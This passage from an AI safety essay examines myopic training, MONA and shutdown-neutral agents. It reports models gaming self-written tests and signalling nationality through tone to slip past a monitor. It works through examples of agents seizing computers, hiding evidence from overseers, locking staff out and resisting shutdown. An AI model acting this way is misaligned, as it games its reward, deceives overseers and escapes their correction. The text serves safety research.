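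In a simulated news recommender, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Rotating the recommenders did not significantly reduce this extra change. It appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so a test on weak systems could have missed it.

Carlsmith thinks outer loops of selection may often exert much weaker pressure than the main training algorithm. But they are hard to avoid completely, since researchers who try several training methods and keep the one that works best are running such a loop.

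### How a goal could outlast the episode

Even if training on ten-minute episodes puts no pressure on a model to optimize for anything later, the model's goal could still extend further. In Carlsmith's example, a model that learns to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes might end up with the goal of collecting as many as possible in ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time.

The choices available in training determine whether it favours one of these goals over the other. Suppose a model can collect one coin a minute by hand, or three a minute once it has built a digging machine. If the machine takes two minutes to build, a model with either goal will build it, because it brings in 24 coins within the episode instead of 10. If the machine takes eight minutes, a model with the ten-minute goal collects 10 coins by hand, while a model with the unlimited goal builds the machine and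 has only 6 coins when the episode ends. Training would then discourage the unlimited goal. It would not do so if every machine in training were quick to build.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why training might produce or preserve the longer-term goal. It may be simpler, because it needs no end date, and training may favour simple solutions. A simpler goal might even earn slightly more reward by leaving more of the model's capacity free for finding coins. Training also doesn't optimise perfectly, so a goal that earns slightly less reward may persist. And evolution could not have selected people for their effects on the world a trillion years from now, yet some people care about such effects. This shows that selection over a short span can produce very long-term goals. It's weaker evidence about how often training will do so, since people also get their goals from culture and argument.

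If developers reward each step they judge useful for a long-term aim, such as a company's profits, they might produce a model that cares about that aim, because caring about it could be the best way to earn the reward. Carlsmith thinks longer episodes and deliberate training for long tasks both affect the chance that the model's goals extend beyond the episode.

On the other hand, a model can ignore everything after the episode without penalty, and training corrects a longer goal whenever pursuing it loses enough reward. This is a good reason to include slow machines in training. But the correction may fail with a model that understands it is in training. If such a model wanted to collect coins indefinitely, it might collect by hand for ten minutes so that training would not change its goal. It would earn full reward and look just like a model with a ten-minute goal. Carlsmith's report on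 scheming is mainly about this possibility.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Google DeepMind's *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) tries to control what training encourages, without assuming that developers can read a model's goals. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want, where no single step would have been enough.

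Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's forecast:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

The approval A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, so it works like a terminal value placed after a single step. The overseer must give it without seeing the outcome. The developer cuts each recorded run into one-step pieces, adds the approval to each step's reward and trains as usual.

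An agent may still, by chance, take a step that makes a later hack possible. But training never passes the later reward back to that step, so the step becomes more likely only if it earned reward or approval itself. *MONA* uses causal diagrams to prove a version of this, in which the agent has an incentive to control its immediate state and reward, but not later ones. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

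### Three tests

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first two, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) performs a task in two steps.

The coding task asks the model to write ten tests for a program and then the program itself. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not coverage. The program's score depends on how many of the model's own tests it passes, with a small penalty for length. Because the model could already solve such problems, the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve.

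After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was gaming the task. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote a program that returned whatever list it received. The MONA-trained model wrote a program that sorted the list. Both methods used the same rewards, and over ten runs of each, the ordinarily trained models scored higher on the tests they wrote themselves, while the MONA-trained models scored higher on separate tests that the models hadn't written.

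In the loan task, the model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. In the artificial data, the correct answer is always "accept" for Welsh applicants and "reject" for English ones, while the applicant's finances indicate the correct answer only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that uses only the finances can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

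With ordinary training, the model exceeded this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English, and to use that tone as a signal when making the decision. Swapping only the nationalities made its score fall sharply. MONA-trained models scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

In one experiment, the researchers reversed the penalty by mistake, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still hinted at nationality instead of stating it, which suggests that the monitor had not taught it to hide what it was doing. The researchers think the model probably tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

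The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, for twice the reward. This hack takes many steps, and it became more common when the agent optimised over more steps.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports percentages from the data that the *MONA* team released. In those experiments, the approval came from a policy the researchers had already computed to behave as they wanted, so the overseer in effect had the right answer. Heath also tried an overseer that learned from examples. It estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely to belong to a hack, and used the difference as the approval.

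| Outcome | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal overseer | MONA, learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Did neither | 0.7% | 0.1% | about 88% |

The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. It is also the best result from small pilots, mostly with a single run per setting. This agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath points out that longer training might bring back the intended behaviour or the hacking.

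*MONA* supports its result with a further experiment, in which the agent started with a policy that always hacked. Training with MONA removed the hacking, so the method doesn't work merely by keeping an agent from discovering the hack.

### Where the method gives no guarantee

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the coding task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge. An agent might also take the first step of a longer hack because that step looks good on its own, though the MONA paper considers this much less dangerous than training that searches for such plans.

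The protection also weakens if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, approval depended on the decision a frozen model made after reading the summary. Hacking returned because the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would decide by nationality without any mention of it.

A longer optimisation horizon doesn't always bring a higher return. *MONA* gives an example with two paths, in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the first path and −1, 10 and −100 on the second would produce this pattern. The first path is ahead after one step, by 1 to −1, but behind after two, by −9 to 9. Only an agent that looks all three steps ahead is certain to choose the better path. A developer therefore can't assume that lengthening the horizon slightly will make an agent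 slightly more capable, or that shortening the horizon will always make the agent safer.

### What short-sighted training costs

How much performance MONA loses depends mainly on the overseer. If the overseer's forecasts are perfect, it loses none, because even a one-step plan is optimal with the right terminal values. If the overseer's approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from each position, MONA does at least as well as the expert. *MONA* assumes perfect optimisation in both cases.

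Real overseers will miss some good plans. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who shared their view would have given it low approval. *MONA* acknowledges that its method would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, and in 2025 its researchers advised against using the method on the systems of the time.

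Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a similar assessment in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's wider safety plan. They warn that naive short-sighted training might produce agents that can't plan for the long term at all, which would rule out many of the uses people want. They propose approval as the remedy and are fairly hopeful that people could supply it even for systems more capable than themselves, since a programmer can often see that a test covers an important case without having thought of the test.

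They don't estimate how large the drawback is, but they call for more experiments to measure it. Several of them, including Shah, also worked on *MONA*, so their assessment isn't independent. The language-model experiments had only two steps, so they are weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps, where the overseer would have to forecast the value of each one.

### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

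Xu and Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the agent itself gives no weight to later consequences. Myopic training may not produce myopic cognition, and even myopic cognition may not produce short-sighted behaviour.

Suppose a button gives an agent 1 unit of reward now but takes 10 from the next episode's agent. An agent that values only its current reward should press it. But, like the stamp collectors in the previous section, it may refuse if it expects earlier agents to have reasoned as it does.

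It may also refuse because it doesn't know when it is acting. Suppose pressing the button instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that sees more than a 10% chance of being past that step expects to lose more than it gains by pressing. Similarly, a model that can't tell whether it is in training or already in use might behave well in training for a reward it could be about to collect.

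A short-term goal can also be the wrong goal. An agent might aim not to press the button, and any sequence of actions fits some short-term goal. Knowing that an agent is short-sighted is therefore never enough to show that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger doubt that this matters much in practice, because the troublesome goals seem more complicated than those that training is likely to produce.

One proposed solution is to give the agent a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which it always defects against its copies and never considers which step it might be in. Causal decision theory comes close, but an agent that follows it would sometimes do better by rewriting itself to follow another theory, so it might not stay short-sighted.

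Another proposal is to keep an action from influencing the overseer's approval of it. Suppose a model plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI. The overseer can't judge the novel well without reading it, but may be persuaded by it if they do. Hiding more of the work from the overseer makes manipulation harder, but it also limits the agent to actions whose benefits are easy to explain.

These are thought experiments about agents that reason carefully about their own reward, and they don't establish that trained models think this way. The MONA experiments also leave the question open, because they measured what models did on the tasks used to train them. We would expect a neutral loan summary both from a model that cares only about the current step and from a model with long-term goals that had nothing to gain from hinting at nationality. *MONA* notes that short-sighted training can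 produce behaviour that extends over many steps, just as training on the next token produces coherent paragraphs.

The gold-coin example suggests a more direct test. Researchers could train a model only on quick machines, where both goals earn the same reward, and then offer it one that takes eight minutes to build. If the model built the machine and could explain that only 6 coins would arrive in time, that would be evidence that its goal extends past the episode. Collecting by hand would be harder to interpret, because a model with the longer goal might have recognised the test.

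## Which corrections from operations research are safe to give an AI agent?

Developers who give an agent a deadline also have to deal with the resulting end effects. A correction is safe if it stops the end effect without restoring a reason to gain or keep power. Operations researchers have only needed to check that a correction stops the end effect, because a production schedule can't take power.

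Suppose an agent earns 1 a day from ordinary work and has T days left. It can instead spend ten days gaining control of other people's computers, earning nothing during those days, and then earn 3 a day. With T = 12, seizing the computers yields 3 × 2 = 6 and ordinary work yields 12, so the agent leaves the computers alone. The agent also looks after a store of spare parts, which saves 0.5 a day and would sell for 3. When fewer than six days remain, selling the parts brings in more than keeping them, so the agent sells them, even though the principal could have used them for years. A safe correction would make the agent keep the parts but would not make the computers worth seizing.

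### Terminal values

If the principal adds 5 to the score for parts still in the store on day 12, the agent never sells them for 3. Applying the same method to everything the agent holds would also put a value on the computers. If that value is above 6, seizing the computers yields more than 12 in total, so the agent seizes them.

A value above 6 may be correct, since control of the computers adds 2 a day and is worth more than 6 to anyone who will use it for over three more days. Better estimates don't remove the incentive to gain power either. If an agent had exact terminal values for everything it holds, a plan of any length would start with the same action as the best endless plan, so the agent would have the same reasons to gain power as one with no deadline.

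The principal could instead value only their own assets and give no credit for passwords, accounts or influence in the agent's hands. Seizing the computers then yields 6 again. This removes the direct reward for holding power at the deadline, but the agent can still use power to add to the principal's assets. If the computers let the agent transfer equipment worth 10 from another department to the principal, seizing them yields 16. Some assets also belong in both categories. A larger computing cluster, for example, may be the principal's property and also give the agent power.

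The principal could deal with much of this by counting each asset only up to the amount that was there at the start, so that the parts still count for 5 and the transferred equipment counts for nothing. This cap would still stop the agent from running down stocks, but the agent would no longer have a reason to make good investments that pay back late, such as replacing a worn-out machine in the last week.

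### Terminal constraints

The principal could also require the agent to leave all the parts in the store and return any access it has gained, which stops it from selling the parts. With T = 12, the computers are still not worth seizing. With T = 20, seizing them yields 3 × 10 = 30, compared with 20 from ordinary work, so the agent seizes them, uses them for ten days and gives them back.

Returning the computers may take time that the agent could have spent earning. If it takes k days, seizing them yields 3(10 − k), which is still more than 20 when k is three or less. So the requirement reduces the gain from temporary power without ruling it out. It also doesn't prevent the agent from doing things that can't be undone in the meantime, such as reading private files before it returns a password.

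An agent facing an inspection may find it easier to satisfy the inspector than to meet the real requirement. If the inspector only counts boxes, the agent can sell the parts for 3, fill the boxes with scrap for 1 and keep the difference. Returned access is harder to check than a storeroom, because an inspector can confirm that an old password works again but may miss an extra account. A time-bounded agent has no reason to delete that account, and it could have sold the login before the inspection.

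The agent may also guard the final state against the people it works for. Suppose the penalty for missing parts is 100 units, and there is a 5% chance that the principal's staff will borrow some on the last day. Locking the staff out is then worth up to 5 units to the agent, more than a third of what it earns in 12 days. The principal can avoid this particular problem by counting parts as present if staff have signed for them. Raising the penalty gives the agent more reason to lock staff out, just as it worsens the problem with a shutdown timer. If the requirement is absolute and the agent can never be certain of meeting it, even a small increase in the probability of success is worth any amount of work.

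These problems are milder than those of an uncapped terminal value. A constraint does not reward extra power, so the agent seeks power only if it helps with the task or with protecting the final state.

### Longer and moving horizons

In operations research, a planner can add extra years to a plan and discard them afterwards. An agent that counts 16 days instead of 12 earns 3 × 6 = 18 by seizing the computers and 16 by ordinary work, so four extra days restore its incentive to seize the computers.

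Discarding the extra days doesn't restore safety. If the principal stops this agent on day 12, the agent will have spent ten days gaining power and two using it, and the principal will have received 6 units of work instead of 12. The agent also expects to earn another 12 units in the four days it is about to lose, which gives it a reason to resist. A schedule on paper doesn't have this problem, because nobody carries out the part the planner discards.

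With a rolling horizon of 12 days, the agent always expects the parts to save 6 over the window, so it never sells them for 3. It also never makes the ten-day investment in power. But a moving window still lets the agent build up power in small steps that each pay off quickly, as Holtman's short-sighted agent showed.

The moving window also removes the guarantee that the agent will stop. A penalty for still being on at the end of the window has no effect, because the end moves later every day. If the principal fixes the penalty to a real date, the agent's window eventually reaches that date, and the end effect can return. Holtman's timer avoids this because the agent's planning model leaves it out. This makes the timer attractive to combine with a rolling horizon, provided that the agent never learns to include it in its plans.

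### Random end dates

A principal can hide the last day by making it random. If the agent stops after each day with a constant probability p, its chance of still running k days later is (1 − p)ᵏ. A reward k days away therefore counts the same as it would with a discount factor of 1 − p, and the agent's best policy doesn't change with the date. Iida and Mori cite the equivalence with discounting as a known result.

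If p is 1/12, the agent expects to run for 12 days, however long it has been running already. Keeping the parts is always worth 0.5 × 12 = 6, so the agent never sells them. But seizing the computers is now worth

3 × (11/12)¹⁰ × 12 ≈ 15.1

Ordinary work is worth 12. An agent with a fixed 12-day deadline leaves the computers alone. If the agent instead stops at a random time, with the same average life, it seizes them because it might run long enough to gain a lot from them.

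The agent also gains by staying on. If it could reduce the daily chance of stopping from 1/12 to 1/120, its expected life would rise from 12 days to 120. Even if this took a whole day without reward, at the old risk, the agent could expect 110 rewarded days instead of 12. The principal could remove this gain by secretly drawing a date in advance and counting no reward after it, whether or not the agent is still on. The agent would still have a reason to resist being switched off on any given day, because it couldn't know that the date had passed.

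A chance of stopping that varies over time acts like a time-varying discount factor. Iida and Mori give a two-state example in which the chance changes after the first step, and no rule that stays the same over time is optimal. They also attach a separate payoff to ending at each date, so a principal can combine a random end with terminal values.

A random end date with a known latest day falls between the two cases. Suppose the last day is equally likely to be any day from 1 to 23, which again averages 12. Seizing the computers is worth about 11.9 and ordinary work is worth 12, so the agent narrowly prefers ordinary work. But if the agent is still running on day 14, it expects only 5.5 more days, counting that one, and sells the parts. Capping the run length weakens the reason to seek power but brings back the end effect.

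### Agents that ignore the odds of different run lengths

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing the reward for staying on by giving the agent preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Given some further conditions, Thornley proves that such an agent is neutral, meaning it never accepts a worse result at each possible run length to make some lengths more likely. It plans as though it couldn't influence when it will be shut down.

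Suppose an agent is summarizing a legal case. It has a 65% chance of being shut down early and a 35% chance of running longer. Its summary will score 3 if it is shut down early and 9 if it runs longer. The agent can spend time on a script that raises the chance of the longer run to 75%, but this lowers the scores to 1 and 7.

| | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected score |
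|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 3 | 9 | 35% | 5.10 |
| Write the script | 1 | 7 | 75% | 5.50 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent doesn't, because the script lowers the score by 2 no matter when shutdown comes.

Neutrality addresses a weakness of deadlines. Unlike the laundry-folding robot with a ten-minute goal, a neutral robot would never spend two minutes locking the door against interruption, because locking it takes two minutes away from folding however long the robot runs. But neutrality doesn't remove other reasons to gain power. A neutral agent that gives later days the same weights as a 1/12 chance of stopping would still values the computers at 15.1, so it seizes them.

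*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward that trains agents towards neutrality. An agent repeats a task many times and earns less when it keeps choosing the same run length. Because it can't tell which lengths it chose before, its best strategy is to choose between them at random and do the task well whichever it chooses. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied this reward to larger agents that collect coins on a grid and to language models.

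In October 2026, the researchers reported that the order of the answer options had partly driven their first language-model results. They repeated the experiments with bigger models and a randomised order. They trained the models on questions whose outcomes were certain and tested them on gambles like the legal summary. The table gives the share of answers in the updated *Towards shutdownable agents* that paid to influence shutdown. In the low-gain test, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

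| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, neutrality reward | Low-gain test, ordinary reward | Low-gain test, neutrality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training moved every model in the intended direction, but a neutral agent would score 0% in all these tests. Added randomness alone probably doesn't explain the change, since it would push answers towards 50%, and two models fell below that in the low-gain test. The models still chose to influence shutdown in 95% to 100% of answers when doing so raised the score at some run length and lowered it at none. However, the tests were multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns, and no model could control when it would actually stop.

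Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality sacrifices too much performance. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A neutral agent chooses between the two lengths at random, even if the longer game contains far more coins. Thorstad compares this agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, jailed or not, they will be richer if they haven't paid, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

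Cullen and colleagues found that their grid agents did 11% to 17% better than ordinarily trained ones on new grids, but they measured performance relative to the best possible result for each run length. That measure leaves out the loss that concerns Thorstad. In practice, an agent can seldom fix its run length with certainty, so a neutral agent would rarely need to choose at random. It would still not spend a minute preventing an accidental shutdown that would cost a week of useful work.

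The tax dodger's reasoning can also produce something like an end effect on every day of a run. If an agent can steal 3 from its principal and the only punishment is shutdown, stealing leaves it 3 richer at every run length, so a neutral agent steals no matter how much work it would lose by being shut down. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down without a struggle and retrain it to avoid theft. This is reasonable when the damage is small enough to repair.

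Researchers also disagree about whether neutrality would last. Suppose an agent has no preference between a short run and either of two long runs, but prefers one long run to the other. It might swap the better long run for the short one, then the short one for the worse long run. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, suggests that agents with such gaps in their preferences will tend to fill them, by making commitments or modifying themselves. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes the claim that these gaps lead an agent into strictly worse choices. An agent can avoid ending up with the worse long run by making a plan and sticking to it, so it doesn't need to fill the gap. It is unknown whether trained agents would plan this way.

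Neutrality doesn't rule out successors either. The discussion published with *Towards shutdownable agents* includes a concession, in reply to a reader, that a neutral agent would build helpers if they improved its results at every run length. The agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them to avoid an early shutdown, which should make them easier to notice.

### Rewards for finishing early

A time penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each day the agent runs, and the agent chooses when to stop. This can stop an agent from using idle time to gain power, like the agent that could spend ten spare days getting into a client's private files. If acceptance of its report is worth 100 points and access to the files raises the chance of acceptance by two percentage points, the access gains the agent 2 points. A penalty of 0.3 points a day subtracts 3 points over those ten days, so the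 agent submits the report and stops.

But power can also help an agent finish sooner. A 12-unit task takes 12 days by ordinary work and 10 + 12/3 = 14 days if the agent seizes the computers first. A 20-unit task takes 20 days by ordinary work but only about 16.7 if it seizes them first. In this example, seizing the computers saves time on any task of more than 15 units. On those tasks, a time penalty gives the agent a reason to seize them, and a larger penalty makes that reason stronger.

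The penalty doesn't remove end effects either. The agent still gives no weight to what happens after it stops, and it now has a reason to skip upkeep that would delay the finish.

*IterResearch* (2025) tested a related incentive, using a discount factor of 0.995 per step to train a language-model agent that researches questions. Discounting encourages an agent to finish early if the whole reward arrives on completion, but to keep going if it earns something every day. With this discount factor, the third step of a successful five-step run earns 7.8% more than the third step of a successful 20-step run. The average run became 5.7% shorter.

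*ProCredit* (2026) calls the same effect a "length tax" and reports that discounting shortened runs in all three of its difficulty groups. These results show that training can make agents finish sooner, but we can't tell from them whether the agents sought less access or left their work in a worse state.

### Letting people value what is left

The principal could ask people to judge the final state instead of calculating its value. The judges might give the agent 5 points for parts in good order, nothing for extra computing power and a deduction for access it shouldn't have. In one version of the training method in *MONA*, the agent maximises its expected rewards over the next M steps plus an overseer's approval of the state and action that follow. This is a truncated plan with a terminal value set by people, and rewards beyond the horizon don't count directly.

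An overseer can withhold credit for useful power, even though an accurate calculation would include it. With T = 20, seizing the computers yields 10 more than ordinary work, so a deduction of more than 10 is enough to deter the agent if it is always applied. If overseers notice the seizure only half the time, the deduction must exceed 20.

The agent may also try to avoid being caught. Suppose seizing the computers is worth 30 before any deduction, ordinary work is worth 20, and the deduction for being caught is 30. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected deduction is 15, so seizing the computers is worth only 15 and the agent prefers ordinary work. If the agent can reduce the chance of detection to 10%, the expected deduction falls to 3 and seizing the computers is worth 27. The agent then prefers to seize them as long as hiding the evidence reduces that value by less than 7.

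Overseers therefore need to forecast how useful the final state will be, recognise power that the agent shouldn't have, and avoid being misled about either, all before they see the outcome.

*MONA* ranks several ways for overseers to decide what to approve. In the safest, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve only actions that would help them do so. This limits the agent to plans the overseers could carry out. Overseers can instead predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task, without seeing what it does next. *MONA* expects this second method to often be the right choice.

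A principal could also hire experts or open a prediction market to get better forecasts. But in the loan task from the previous section, traders might notice the hidden hints about nationality, correctly predict a high reward and never mention the hints. The least safe option in the ranking is for overseers to watch the real outcome and calculate the reward as ordinary training would, which removes the benefit entirely.

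Overseers' forecasts don't have to be perfect. *MONA* added random errors to the approval in its grid task and still found a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. But random errors are easier to cope with than deliberate attempts to fool the overseer, and the grid task didn't test how well an overseer judges what an agent leaves behind at a deadline.

### How the corrections compare

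In the table, "tested" means that researchers have run relevant experiments or planning models, and "analysis" means that the entry rests on arguments and worked examples. Operations researchers test the quality of plans, so their tests count only towards the end-effect column.

| Correction | Does it stop the end effect? | Effect on reasons to gain or keep power | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal value for everything the agent holds | Yes, if the values are accurate | Restores them, even if the values are accurate | End effect tested; power analysis |
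| Terminal value for the principal's assets, capped at the starting level | Stops stocks running down, but not underinvestment | No direct reward for extra power; some reason to guard the assets | Analysis |
| Terminal constraint | Stops stocks running down, if inspection is reliable | Leaves temporary power worthwhile; adds a reason to guard the final state | End effect tested; power analysis |
| Longer horizon | Moves it beyond the period of interest | Restores reasons that the shorter deadline removed | End effect tested; power analysis |
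| Rolling horizon | Yes, if the window is long enough | Blocks slow projects but not gradual accumulation; no promise of stopping | End effect tested; power analysis |
| Constant chance of stopping | Hides the last step | Makes slow projects more attractive than a fixed deadline with the same average; rewards staying on | Equivalence to discounting proved; the rest analysis |
| Neutrality about run length | Only in part, because shutdown no longer deters misconduct | Removes reasons to pay for a longer run; leaves other uses of power | Influence on shutdown tested on multiple-choice questions; the rest analysis |
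| Time penalty | No | Discourages using idle time to gain power; rewards power that speeds up the task | Shorter runs tested with discounting; the rest analysis |
| Terminal value set by overseers | Yes, if they forecast well | Can withhold credit for power; adds a reason to mislead overseers | Related training method tested on short tasks; use at a deadline analysis |
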